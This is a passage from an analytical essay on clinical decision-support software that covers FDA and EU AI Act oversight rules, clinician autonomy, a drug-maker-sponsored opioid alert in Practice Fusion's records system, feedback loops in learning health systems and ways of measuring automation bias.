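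There is a good case for the exception, because when a patient's findings leave one plausible diagnosis, a rule that favours lists gives developers a reason to add diagnoses that nobody believes. But with a single answer, Osei only has to agree, not compare options as she would with a list. The FDA gives examples of cases with only one appropriate option, but no procedure for establishing that no other option is reasonable. In practice, the developer will often decide that first, although it is a large part of the judgement that the clinician is supposed to supply.

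### The paired examples

For several functions the FDA describes one version that it intends to leave alone and a close relative that it will regulate.

| Left alone | Regulated | What differs |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts an event in the next 24 hours | Urgency |
| The same prediction | Adds genetic variants with no established relevance | Evidence for an input |
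| Recommends an antibiotic from symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics | Also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose infection | A signal as input |
| Picks a care pathway for chronic low back pain | Picks one for acute back pain after an injury | Urgency |
| Drafts a report from a radiologist's findings | Analyses the image to produce the findings | An image as input |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Predicts death in hospital from near real-time measurements | Urgency |

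The two cardiovascular examples could use identical inputs. Suppose a program gives Mrs. Hale a 20% chance of a heart attack or stroke within ten years. Osei can repeat the blood pressure reading, compare the figure with a published guideline and discuss it with Mrs. Hale next month. If the program instead gives a 20% chance within 24 hours, Osei has to decide at once whether to send her to hospital.

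The FDA does not say how many hours or days make a decision urgent. If a program predicts hospital admission for heart failure from measurements such as daily heart rate and blood pressure, the FDA treats it as time-critical, even though a clinician might have days to respond.

Several drugs can treat a urinary infection like Mrs. Hale's, so the exception for a sole appropriate option might not apply to her. The inputs in the FDA's antibiotic example also leave out the patient's current medicines, so software built that way could recommend a drug that interacts with her warfarin. Disclosing the inputs would help, because Osei could then notice that her medicines are missing.

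A second regulated program resembles the report-drafting one but bases a specific diagnosis on information that nobody can trace to well-accepted sources. A language model that draws on all its training text would probably have trouble avoiding that category, while one that answers only from named guidelines and links to them has a better chance.

### From "can review" to "does not rely primarily"

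The statute assumes that a clinician who can review the basis for advice will do so, and therefore will not rely primarily on the advice. A developer can give clinicians the opportunity to review the basis but cannot ensure that they use it.

Clinicians may not review the basis for a recommendation even when they can, as McDonald found in 1980 when he kept the articles his reminders cited nearby. His was an early system, but reading a linked guideline takes the same effort, and clinicians may now have less time.

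A clinician can review the basis for a recommendation and still depend on the software. Suppose Osei reads the reasons for an antibiotic recommendation, finds them correct and signs the order. If the software did not account for the patient's warfarin, its reasons will not mention it, and she may not think of it. Experiments can test whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice. Conversely, Osei might skip the review without relying on the advice, because she had already chosen the same drug independently.

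The phrase "rely primarily" is open to interpretation. It makes more sense to ask how Osei could defend her decision afterwards than whether different advice would have changed it, which would cover too much. An alert that reminds her of the warfarin changes her decision, but once she remembers the interaction she can weigh the danger herself. She has exercised judgement if she can give medical reasons that hold up without the software's endorsement, and has relied primarily on the software if she can say only that it recommended the drug. Nobody can tell from the labelling which of these happened.

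### Whether a description of training data can check one output

The FDA describes a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developer tells clinicians that it trained the program on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, but the program still fails the independent-review criterion. Clinicians cannot see exactly which information it uses or which variables most influenced a recommendation. They also don't know details such as the ethnicity and breast density of the patients in the training cases, or whether the developer kept the validation data separate.

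Those details about the data would help a clinician decide whether to trust the program in general, but not help her spot a particular mistake. Suppose a validation study finds that a program's recommendations are right 90% of the time. Osei then has the same reason to trust each of 100 recommendations, and she cannot tell from the study which ten or so are wrong.

Results for subgroups are more useful. If patients over 70 made up a tenth of the study and the program was right for only 60% of them, it was right for about 93% of the others. Osei should then trust it less for Mrs. Hale, who is 74. But Osei still can't tell from an error rate for that age group whether this recommendation is one of the errors.

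To check a single recommendation, Osei needs information specific to it. Software that applies a guideline can show which of Mrs. Hale's results met which criterion, and Osei can look the criterion up. A statistical model can list the variables that mattered most, which lets her catch a wrong body weight or a missing drug. She will find it much harder to tell whether the model gave correct facts the right importance. For that she needs evidence from outside the software, such as another test or her own examination of the patient. A description of the training data is probably most useful to the hospital when it decides whether to buy the product.

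### The case for and against the test

The test leaves clinicians to check advice when they can examine the grounds for it. The FDA oversees the software when they cannot, because the decision is urgent or the reasoning is hidden. The FDA therefore does not have to license every order set and vaccination reminder, and hospitals can improve such tools quickly. Developers also have a reason to disclose how their products work, since they can lose the exclusion if they don't.

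This arrangement fails for products whose recommendations clinicians could check but don't. The FDA has not reviewed these products because clinicians can check the recommendations themselves, but clinicians may stop checking because the advice is usually right. The criteria concern what the developer intends, which the agency can judge from design and labelling, not how often clinicians open an explanation or how many wrong recommendations they accept. The same product can therefore be unregulated whether a hospital's clinicians question its recommendations or approve them all.

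The test also sorts software by how easily a clinician can review it rather than by how accurate it is. Software that gives mediocre advice may therefore stay outside the definition if it is transparent, and an opaque program remains a device even if it did well in trials. Congress allowed the Secretary of Health and Human Services to bring a function back under regulation, after notice and public comment, by finding that it would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. But the Secretary first has to learn of the danger, and nobody is required to test excluded software before it goes on sale.

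Without licensing more software, the FDA could make the independent-review criterion better reflect how clinicians behave. It already says that some developers may need usability testing to find out whether their software meets the criterion. If those tests included deliberately wrong recommendations, developers would learn how many of these errors clinicians catch.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

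Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, instead requires human oversight of systems that the Act already classes as high-risk. These include AI medical devices that EU device law requires an outside body to assess. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on the output automatically or too much. Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

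In the United States, software can fall outside device regulation if clinicians are able to question it, whereas EU regulation makes that ability one of its requirements. Article 14 also covers the risk that a person who is free to reject advice may still accept too much of it. Its remedy is fairly weak, because a clinician can know about automation bias and still be subject to it, and a provider might try to comply with little more than a warning and a training module.

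As of December 2026, these duties do not apply to makers of AI medical devices. The Act set August 2027 as the starting date, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to August 2028.

### The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper

Language models fit the American test badly, because a developer cannot list in advance everything a clinician might type or the model might answer. On 18 August 2026 the FDA opened a consultation on devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, changes no policy and leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers.

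The FDA's discussion paper proposes to rate each function on two axes, according to *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) by the law firm Crowell & Moring. The first is how independently the software acts, from giving information that does not direct the user, to giving information that does, to acting under a professional's supervision, to acting fully autonomously. The second is how much harm could follow from relying on a wrong output. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would rank below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Advice alone can also rank high. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps developers through FDA review, gives the examples of advice on whether to go to the emergency department with chest pain and how to adjust insulin.

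In this scheme, independent review is a matter of degree. The FDA is considering a higher risk rating for measurements and test results that users cannot verify. It also asks about tools for generalists as opposed to specialists, and about conversations that become more directive as they go on. Osei, for example, might ask a chatbot which antibiotics treat urinary infections and eventually be told to stop Mrs. Hale's warfarin. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), notes that the agency links the user's ability to evaluate an output to the independent-review criterion. But the FDA's paper does not change existing CDS policy.

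More than 500 comments followed, and their advice differed widely, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, broadly likes the two axes. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), it asks for objective criteria and worked examples because two developers could now rate similar products differently. The Chamber also fears that small differences in rating could bring large differences in regulation, leading companies to design around the category boundaries instead of the risk. It wants the FDA to decide whether a function is a device before rating it.

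The law firm Covington had raised that last point in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), adding that the FDA's paper does not connect the ratings to the existing low-, moderate- and high-risk device classes. Law360's *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns* reports that some lawyers question the FDA's authority over devices that can do a doctor's work. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want the agency to make developers responsible for the devices' safety and performance.

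In *Regulating a Moving Target*, Lenz (2026) compares the axes with the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. As software becomes more autonomous, oversight decreases and a wrong output is more likely to cause harm. This assumes that supervisors catch errors. If a clinician approves nearly every order the software prepares, supervised action may be almost as dangerous as autonomous action, and the scheme would underestimate the risk.

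Only some of the FDA's proposed tests could examine that assumption. A shadow deployment, in which the software runs in a working clinic without affecting care, can show how often the advice is wrong but not how often clinicians notice the errors. To measure that, a developer would have to run a study in which clinicians see the advice and decide what to do with it.

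## Clinical autonomy under alerts, defaults and learning health systems

Clinical autonomy is a clinician's control over diagnosis and treatment, exercised through their own judgement. Software can reduce that control, for example by blocking an order. Clinicians can also keep full control but stop using their judgement, because they accept every suggestion the software makes. People who disagree about whether CDS threatens autonomy often mean different things by "autonomy".

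### Three meanings of autonomy

Autonomy can mean freedom from interference. A clinician has this freedom when nobody stops her from ordering the treatment she has chosen or makes her order a different one. Budgets, compulsory protocols and blocked orders all reduce it.

Autonomy can also mean deciding for one's own reasons. A clinician does this if she chooses a treatment because of facts about the patient that she has understood and weighed, and would choose differently if those facts were different. She can take advice from a colleague or a program and still decide for her own reasons, provided that she treats the advice as something to consider and not as an order.

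Doctors also speak of the autonomy of their profession, meaning its collective control of its own standards. A strict guideline leaves an individual doctor less discretion, but if a specialist society wrote it, other doctors are restricting her.

Funer and Wiesing (2024), in *Physician's autonomy in the face of AI support*, distinguish an individual doctor's personal autonomy, which lets her refuse to perform an abortion on grounds of conscience, for example, from her professional autonomy, which is her discretion to judge what is medically indicated and propose it to the patient. They expect AI to affect only professional autonomy. This is narrower than a patient's autonomy, because doctors need good reasons for the treatments they recommend, whereas patients may refuse treatment for any reason or none. Funer and Wiesing argue that doctors, like patients, need information and understanding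 to decide autonomously. A clinician who cannot assess an AI recommendation has therefore lost some autonomy, even if she is free to reject it.

Researchers who study autonomy often use a broader list. Grosser, Düvel and colleagues (2025), in *Studying the Potential Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Physician Autonomy*, adopt seven components proposed by Schulz and Harrison. The three social and economic components are control over specialty and place of work, over earnings, and over the kind and amount of work. The four clinical ones are control over which patients to accept, over diagnosis and treatment, over the evaluation of care, and over other professionals. CDS bears most directly on diagnosis and treatment. It can also affect evaluation, because it records overrides, and relations with other professionals, because a nurse can read the same advice as the doctor. But the list mainly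 describes freedom from outside limits, so a doctor could have all seven kinds of control and still accept every recommendation without thinking.

### Two doctors accept the same advice

Suppose the software warns Dr. Osei that the antibiotic she has chosen for Mrs. Hale interacts with warfarin, and suggests another. Osei reads the warning, considers how unstable Mrs. Hale's recent clotting tests have been, asks whether Mrs. Hale has taken the suggested drug before, and accepts the suggestion. Now suppose her colleague Dr. Marsh, who has an identical patient, accepts it because that is the quickest way to close the window. Marsh's order and the record of it are the same as Osei's.

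Both doctors remain free from interference, but only Osei has used her own reasoning to decide. If the patient mentioned a severe reaction to the suggested drug that was missing from her record, Osei would reject the advice and Marsh might not.

The profession's control of its standards depends on who wrote the rule, so it is the same in both cases. Marsh has at least deferred to other doctors if a committee of infection specialists wrote it, but he has deferred to the vendor if the vendor included it for fear of being sued.

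Acting by reflex can still be consistent with good judgement. Marsh might have studied this alert last year, found it reliable and decided to follow it unless something seemed wrong. His own reasons would then support the habit, as long as he still noticed exceptions. If autonomy means acting on reasons, a third doctor who dismissed every alert unread would be no more autonomous than one who accepted them all, even though her overrides might look independent.

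### Alert fatigue and override rates

An alert that interrupts a clinician takes some of her attention but leaves her options unchanged. If it reminds her of something she had forgotten, she has better reasons for her decision. If most alerts are useless, she may stop reading them, which is known as alert fatigue. In *What hinders the uptake of computerized decision support systems in hospitals?* (Liberati, Ruggiero and colleagues, 2017), a physician in an Italian hospital says that when five alerts appear and "four and a half are useless", doctors start to ignore them all.

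In one of the older studies that Ridgely and Greenberg cite, clinicians went ahead with 88% of the drug orders that set off an alert. We can't tell from such a rate alone whether clinicians were using their judgement or dismissing alerts out of fatigue. Suppose that 10 of every 100 alerts matter at each of two hospitals. In one, clinicians read the alerts and override the 90 that don't matter. In the other, they override 90 at random, so on average they dismiss nine of the ten that matter. Both hospitals have an override rate of 90%, and telling them apart requires checking the overrides against patients' charts.

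### Defaults and audits

A default also leaves every option open, but when the order screen fills in a three-day course and Osei has no view about the length, the people who set the default have chosen it for her. This may be good, since it lets her think about the warfarin instead. As long as she would notice a patient who needed longer treatment, she has still decided for her own reasons.

Auditing can discourage clinicians from disagreeing with the advice they are given. If the hospital stores each override and asks for a reason, accepting the advice is easier than overriding it. In the studies that Grosser and Düvel's team reviewed, some doctors feared that hospitals would use AI to search their past consultations for errors, and some feared legal trouble if they disagreed with it.

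Clinicians can also use such records to gain control over the software. A physician at an Italian cancer hospital told Liberati and colleagues that a course of antibiotics for pneumonia always lasts at least a few days, so the staff could set the system to alert them only after that time. Doctors who can change a rule this way have some of the profession's control over standards within their own hospital.

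### A hard stop against the warfarin interaction

A hard stop directly reduces freedom from interference because it blocks the order. A nearly hard stop usually leaves a way round, such as a call to the pharmacy. Brian Strom and colleagues tested one in a randomised trial published in 2010, using the same two drugs as in Mrs. Hale's case, warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. They assigned 1,981 clinicians at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia either to receive the new alert or to continue standard practice.

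The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 111 of 194 alerts in the hard-stop group (57.2%) and in 20 of 148 cases in the control group (13.5%). Few interventions change prescribing that much. But Penn Medicine reports that the university's ethics board stopped the trial after six months because treatment had been delayed for four patients in the hard-stop group, two waiting for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. Penn Medicine says none was harmed, although the researchers considered the delays clinically important.

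The main measure was whether clinicians complied with the alert, regardless of whether complying was right for the patient. A doctor who switched to a safer antibiotic counted as a success, and so did one who gave up on a drug that the patient needed. Some patients on warfarin do need trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which is the standard treatment for one serious form of pneumonia, and a doctor may reasonably prescribe both and test the patient's blood more often. Clinicians reordered the drug after 43% of the hard-stop alerts, and many evidently thought they had a reason to, or at least wanted the drug enough to try again.

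The four delays amount to about one for every 49 alerts in the hard-stop group. An ordinary alert does most harm when an inattentive clinician clicks through it. A hard stop prevents that, but it can harm the patient of an attentive clinician who has good reason for the order. The researchers noticed the delays because they were monitoring a trial. A hospital that installs a hard stop outside a trial might see only that prescribing had improved.

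### Practice Fusion and the alert that a drug maker paid for

Practice Fusion sold electronic health record software to doctors' practices. In 2016 Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin, paid it nearly $1 million to add an alert about pain to the software. Purdue's marketing department supplied the money and helped design the alert.

Li and Zhou (2025), in *The Impact of Manipulated CDS Algorithm on Opioid Prescribing Decision*, use court documents to describe how Practice Fusion's alert worked. The software first prompted the doctor to record a pain score, then to complete a questionnaire about the patient's pain. If the patient reported a score of four or more twice within four months, or the doctor diagnosed chronic pain, a drop-down menu of treatments appeared. Most of the options came from an article in a leading medical journal, but Practice Fusion added "Opioid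 Therapy". The menu offered long-acting opioids even to patients whose pain was not severe or chronic, against the warnings on the drugs' labels. The alert appeared more than 230 million times between July 2016 and spring 2019.

Practice Fusion admitted in 2020 that it took kickbacks from the opioid company, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million*. The settlement also covered thirteen other arrangements with drug companies, but those remain allegations. The government alleged that in some cases companies chose the guidelines behind an alert, set the criteria for showing it or drafted its wording. An independent body must now approve any sponsored CDS before Practice Fusion can use it. Purdue pleaded guilty in November 2020, and its chairman admitted that one purpose of the prompt was to increase sales, according to the U.S. Department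 of Justice's *Purdue Pharma L.P. Pleads Guilty To Federal Felonies*.

Li and Zhou tested whether the alert changed prescribing by comparing 5,401 physicians who had adopted Practice Fusion's records system before the scheme began with physicians in the same areas and specialties who used other vendors' systems. They counted the long-acting opioid prescriptions that each physician's Medicare patients filled.

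| Period | Practice Fusion users, mean claims a year | Comparison physicians, mean claims a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–2015, before the alert | 16.2 | 17.5 |
| 2016–2018, alert active for most of the period | 13.7 | 13.9 |
| 2019–2021, alert removed | 9.5 | 8.7 |

Prescribing fell in both groups as regulators tightened the rules on opioids, but it fell less among Practice Fusion's users. After adjusting for differences between patients, areas and individual physicians, Li and Zhou estimate that users wrote 5.9% more of these prescriptions while the alert was active than they otherwise would have, and 11.6% more after it was removed.

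The study is observational, and its data show which physicians used the company's records but not which of them saw the alert or clicked on the menu. Several checks still support the interpretation. The two groups had followed similar trends before the alert, and prescriptions for short-acting opioids, which the alert did not promote, did not change significantly. The extra prescriptions went to more patients rather than in larger amounts to each, which suggests that the lasting effect was not due to addicted patients returning for more. The effect also persisted among physicians who had moved or changed employer and so had new patients. It was smaller in states where the settlement attracted more public attention, while state limits on opioids made little difference.

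Practice Fusion's alert never blocked an order, and any physician could choose something else from the menu or ignore it. Physicians were completely free from interference, but this did not protect them, because the sponsor influenced their reasons instead by presenting its product as one of several options that appeared to come from the medical literature. The profession also lost some control of its standards, because a marketing department had helped decide what counted as ordinary treatment for pain. After 2019, physicians who had absorbed that view could act on it without the software and believe the judgement was entirely their own.

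### What clinicians say about their own control

*Exploring the role of professional identity* (Ackerhans, Huynh and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 131 studies of CDS in use or in preparation. Clinicians described a threat to their control, autonomy or role in 58 of the studies and an enhancement in 15. These figures count the studies in which the subject came up, so they do not show what proportion of clinicians held each view.

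Seniority seems to explain some of the disagreement. In one study in the review, senior doctors insisted that they should not surrender their autonomy to the software, while junior doctors felt that it gave them more autonomy because they depended less on senior colleagues. Both accounts could be accurate, because senior doctors compare using the software with deciding alone, while juniors compare it with asking a superior. But juniors don't always gain this independence. One reported often looking at the guidelines, but only after superiors had given different instructions.

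Software can also shift authority between professions. Liberati and colleagues interviewed 30 doctors, nurses, managers and computer staff at four Italian hospitals, two of which had CDS. A surgeon at a hospital without it worried that a nurse might notice a doctor departing from the advice and conclude that the doctor had made a mistake. A nurse at a hospital with CDS saw much the same thing as an advantage. She could quickly check an unfamiliar drug and ask about the prescription, and most doctors did not mind. On Schulz and Harrison's list, this reduces the doctor's control over other professionals, but the nurse is better able to use her own judgement and the patient has a second person looking for errors.

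Liberati and colleagues grouped the attitudes in their interviews into six types, according to how much control interviewees felt they had over the software. Those who felt little control feared for their autonomy, and some expected lawyers to use the software's advice against them. Those who felt more control complained about irrelevant alerts and clumsy screens. Attitudes did not correspond to the hospitals' equipment, and people in the same hospital often disagreed.

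Many clinicians in this research were giving their views on software they had to imagine. The 2025 scoping review by Grosser and colleagues found only seven eligible studies, and only one of these deliberately recruited doctors with experience of medical AI. The others showed participants videos or written scenarios. Five of the seven reported fears that AI would weaken doctors' control over clinical decisions, while four reported that AI might strengthen that control, especially for less experienced doctors, by confirming their decisions or suggesting new options.

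Clinicians who have used a system seem less worried about their autonomy. For *Investigating the Potential Effects of Medical AI Systems on Physician Autonomy*, Grosser, Sauerbach and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven German hospital doctors who had worked with an AI tool for choosing antibiotics in sepsis. Most expected no loss of clinical autonomy, though some thought that savings from AI could lead to pressure to cut costs. All seven had taken part in the project developing the tool, so they may have been more favourable to it than their colleagues.

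For *Potentials and challenges of next generation sequencing-guided individualized treatment*, Trang, Barrenechea-Pulache and colleagues (2026) held a focus group with eleven South African health workers who had treated drug-resistant tuberculosis using a program that reads the genome of the patient's bacteria and recommends drugs. The group felt that responsibility and autonomy remained with them. Yet one member did not know many of the resistance patterns in the reports and said, "I have to trust what it says." This person was free to reject the recommendation but had little basis for doing so. Some members were also uneasy when the program departed from their treatment guidelines, so they were using the profession's standards to check advice they could not assess directly.

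Doctors' stated values can differ from what they do, even within one interview. Huang, Lim and colleagues (2024), in *Doctors' perception on the ethical use of AI-enabled clinical decision support systems*, asked 30 hospital doctors in Singapore about an imaginary AI tool that recommended antibiotics. When its advice conflicted with their own opinion, most preferred to use their clinical judgement. In another scenario, the hospital had trained the tool on its own patients, and the patient was a tourist from South India who might carry different bacteria. Fourteen doctors saw the problem only after the interviewer asked where the data came from, and six did not address it at all. Their preference for their own judgement was probably sincere, but it did not ensure that they would notice when the tool's advice might not suit the patient.

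Interviews are good evidence of why clinicians resist or accept a product, but poor evidence of how much it influences their decisions, because clinicians can't report following a default they didn't notice. The Philadelphia trial and the opioid study measured prescribing instead. Clinicians in the Philadelphia trial would certainly have noticed that something was blocking their orders. The opioid alert changed prescribing less, but gave physicians no obvious reason to feel overruled.

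### The duty to contribute to learning

In a learning health system, Osei's decisions affect future patients as well as her own, because analysts use her records to revise the advice. Faden, Kass and colleagues (2013), in *An Ethics Framework for a Learning Health Care System*, argue that clinicians therefore have a professional duty to take part in learning. They reject the sharp line that American research ethics had drawn since the 1970s between research, which needs special oversight, and ordinary care. They point out that concerns about research oversight almost halted the expansion of a programme that prevented bloodstream infections in intensive care and saved thousands of lives. They also argue that a health system cannot be just, safe or affordable without constantly updated evidence about which treatments work.

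Their framework has seven obligations:

1. Respect the rights and dignity of patients.
2. Respect clinicians' judgement.
3. Give each patient optimal care.
4. Avoid imposing nonclinical risks and burdens on patients.
5. Address health inequalities.
6. Conduct continuous learning that improves care.
7. Contribute to the common purpose of improving care, a duty that falls on patients.

None of these duties automatically outranks the others. Clinicians, researchers, administrators and those who pay for care all have a duty to conduct learning, and all but the clinicians have a duty to respect clinicians' judgement. By judgement, Faden and colleagues mean a clinician's considered beliefs about how best to care for a patient, given the evidence, her experience and the patient's values. They argue for respecting it because it can lead to better treatment and because clinicians are often well placed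 to find out what a patient cares about. Both reasons concern the patient, so an administrator who wants to restrict judgement has to consider how much the restriction would affect patients' health and choices.

Suppose the hospital wants to know whether three or five days of an antibiotic is better for ordinary urinary infections. It sets the default to three days in some months and five in others, and compares the results. Osei can change the default for any patient, so the study restricts her very little, and on this view she ought to take part and record her reasons when she changes the default. The hospital would need a much stronger justification to enforce the five-day course with a hard stop.

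Commentators also wanted to update oversight, as The Hastings Center's *Experts Propose Overhaul of Ethics Oversight of Research* (2013) notes, but some objected that the line between research and care matters more than the framework allows. Osei's patients expect her to choose a treatment for their sake, while a study also aims to benefit people she will never meet. These aims are usually compatible when both treatments are reasonable, but they can conflict when she suspects, but cannot prove, that one treatment is worse for her patient. Critics also wanted a clearer account of who should provide independent oversight.

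The duty to contribute also needs limits. Piasecki and Dranseika (2021), in *Balancing professional obligations and risks to providers in learning healthcare systems*, accept the duty but point out that research within a hospital can reveal sensitive information about the institution and damage its relationships. Rethinking Clinical Trials, a resource on trials built into routine care, discusses clinicians who object to such a trial because they believe it will make patients worse off. It considers this objection usually hard to sustain, because clinicians are often not experts in trial design, but suggests that the organisers might still excuse a clinician who sincerely holds it. Excusing the clinician would protect her patients only if it also kept them out of the trial.

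### How decisions that follow the software become evidence for it

A learning health system needs clinicians' decisions to contain information that the software did not have. Suppose antibiotics A and B work equally well for an infection, and doctors give each to 500 of every 1,000 patients. A new program then recommends A. Doctors accept the advice by reflex for 800 of the next 1,000 patients. They weigh the choice for the other 200 and prescribe A to half and B to half. The records now show 900 patients on A and 100 on B.

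If developers train the next version to imitate clinicians' choices, A will be the choice in 90% of its training examples, up from 50% before. This increase reflects no new knowledge about either drug, since only 200 of the decisions were independent of the program, and those split 100 to 100. Suppose doctors then see in the new version that 90% of their colleagues choose A, and reflex acceptance rises to 900 patients in 1,000. If doctors again split evenly over the rest, the next set of records will have 950 patients on A. The override rate will have fallen from 10% to 5%, and the hospital may conclude that the advice has improved.

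Comparing patients' outcomes is better than counting doctors' choices, but the comparison is less precise when most patients get the same drug. If each drug fails in 10% of ordinary patients, the margin of error for the difference between them is about 3.7 percentage points with 500 patients on each, and about 6.2 points with 900 on one and 100 on the other. With the uneven split, the hospital is less likely to notice if B is somewhat better.

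The patients who receive B may also be unusual, because doctors who depart from advice often have a reason. Suppose that, on either drug, 10% of ordinary infections and 30% of complicated ones fail to clear. If half of those 100 patients have complicated infections, B's failure rate will be 20%, while A's will stay near 10% if nearly all its patients are ordinary. B then appears twice as likely to fail, which seems to support the program's advice even though the drugs work equally well.

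Analysts can reduce these errors by recording whether the doctor saw the advice before choosing, adjusting for how ill the patients were, and reading the reasons for overrides. The surest method is to randomize the default among patients for whom either drug is reasonable, as in a pragmatic trial, which tests treatments under everyday conditions. In *Challenges in the Ethics and Implementation of Learning Health Care Systems*, Califf, Faden and colleagues (2023) consider such trials an important part of a learning system when their results feed back into care.

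Li and Zhou's results suggest that a feedback loop of this kind could outlast the software that began it, although they did not study one. An analyst might try to remove the Practice Fusion alert's influence from opioid data by excluding every visit at which it had appeared. The prescriptions from 2019 to 2021 would remain and would look like independent judgements, even though the alert had helped to form the habits behind some of them.

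### Whether autonomy matters only for patients' sake

Funer and Wiesing hold that a doctor's professional autonomy is legitimate only as a means of promoting patients' health and well-being while respecting their wishes. They think anything that serves those ends better may justifiably replace or limit the doctor's discretion. A doctor has no right to ignore software that reliably helps patients. She may still reject a particular recommendation, and sometimes must, if she has reason to think it is wrong for the patient.

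This explains why it is not unjust to interrupt Osei with an allergy alert. It also means that the case for a hard stop depends on evidence that it prevents more harm from bleeding than it causes by delaying treatment. The Philadelphia trial could not settle that because its main measure was prescribing.

But somebody has to judge what serves patients. Practice Fusion presented its pain alert as unbiased medical information. If clinicians had to defer whenever a vendor or hospital claimed a benefit, fewer people could discover that the claim was false. This is still an argument about patients' welfare, so it is compatible with Funer and Wiesing's view. But a fair comparison must therefore include rare failures, which an average taken while the software is working well will miss. It should also include future patients, who benefit when some of today's decisions are made independently of the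 program.

Another objection is about fairness to the clinician. If a hard stop prevents Osei from giving a drug that Mrs. Hale needs, it would be unfair to hold Osei responsible for the delay, whether or not hard stops help patients on average. Fairness is therefore a reason to match clinicians' responsibility to their control even if patients do no better as a result, so "only" is too strong. Fairness doesn't give Osei a right to prescribe a worse treatment, but it does require the hospital either to let her override the block when she states a medical reason or to accept responsibility for what the block does.

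## Automation bias and the experiments that measure it

A clinician who accepts advice by reflex, as Dr. Marsh did, does no harm while the advice is right. Researchers study what happens when it is wrong by giving clinicians cases with faulty advice and counting how often they follow it. Researchers usually attribute the resulting errors to automation bias.

*Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on hiring software, quotes the formal definition of automation bias by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The result may be an error of commission or omission, but the definition concerns how a person reaches a decision. Experimenters can rarely observe that process, so they count wrong answers, and a clinician may give a wrong answer after wrong advice for reasons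 other than automation bias.

### Other explanations for the same error

Suppose a program reads a patient's electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and reports atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. The rhythm is in fact normal, but Dr. Osei signs the report.

A clinician may stop looking at tracings that a program has already read. This is complacency, which means not watching a system closely enough. According to *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, people are least likely to catch errors when the system has generally been reliable, they are doing several tasks at once and they are at the end of a shift. Complacency overlaps with automation bias, because a clinician who has stopped checking will also accept wrong advice.

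Anchoring is the tendency to give too much weight to the first information received, whoever supplies it. If a nurse had said "atrial fibrillation" before Osei looked at the tracing, Osei might have made the same mistake.

Osei may also have had good reason to trust the program. If it correctly reads 95 of every 100 such tracings and she correctly reads 80, it makes sense for her to follow it unless she can see why it would be wrong this time. She will then be wrong about five times in 100, and those errors are not evidence that she trusted it too much.

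Finally, Osei may not read ECGs well enough to judge the program's reading. In that case the program has misinformed her, as a misprinted textbook would. Automation bias in the strict sense requires that she had good evidence of a normal rhythm, or could easily have obtained it, and gave it too little weight because the program's reading contradicted it.

### How researchers measure it

The strictest common measure counts cases in which a clinician first gives a correct answer without help, then sees wrong advice and changes to a wrong answer. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) proposed this measure in their systematic review, *Automation bias*, and called such a case a negative consultation. The measure excludes clinicians who never knew the answer, so it largely rules out misinformation as an explanation. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* cites an older study of a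 diagnostic program in which clinicians replaced their own correct decision with the program's wrong one in 6% of cases.

The measure requires the clinician to commit to an answer before seeing any advice, whereas much clinical software gives its advice before the clinician has decided. It also includes some reasonable changes of mind, since a clinician who knows that the software is usually better than she is will sometimes have good reason to give up a correct answer. People also change their answers without any advice, so researchers need to know how often that happens.

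Other studies measure over-reliance more loosely. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making*, Yan, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked three physicians to rank three AI models' answers to 315 cases by how willing they would be to adopt them. The researchers counted it as over-reliance when a physician ranked a wrong answer first. But the physicians had to rank one answer first even when all three were wrong, and they did not record their own diagnosis beforehand.

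When the answer is a number, researchers can also calculate the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist first estimates that 20% of the cells in a sample are cancerous, the software says 40%, and she settles on 30%. She has moved 10 of the 20 percentage points toward the software's estimate, so the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. The weight measures how much the advice influenced her, whether or not it was accurate.

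### A worked example

A hypothetical clinician is right in 80% of cases and a computer aid in 90%, and their errors are independent. She accepts 70% of the aid's corrections when she is wrong, and half of its misleading suggestions when she is right.

| Clinician alone | Aid | Share of all cases | After seeing the advice | Correct in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 72% | She keeps her answer | 72% |
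| Wrong | Right | 18% | She accepts 70% of the corrections | 12.6% |
| Right | Wrong | 8% | She resists half of the misleading suggestions | 4% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2% | She stays wrong | 0% |
| Total | | 100% | | 88.6% |

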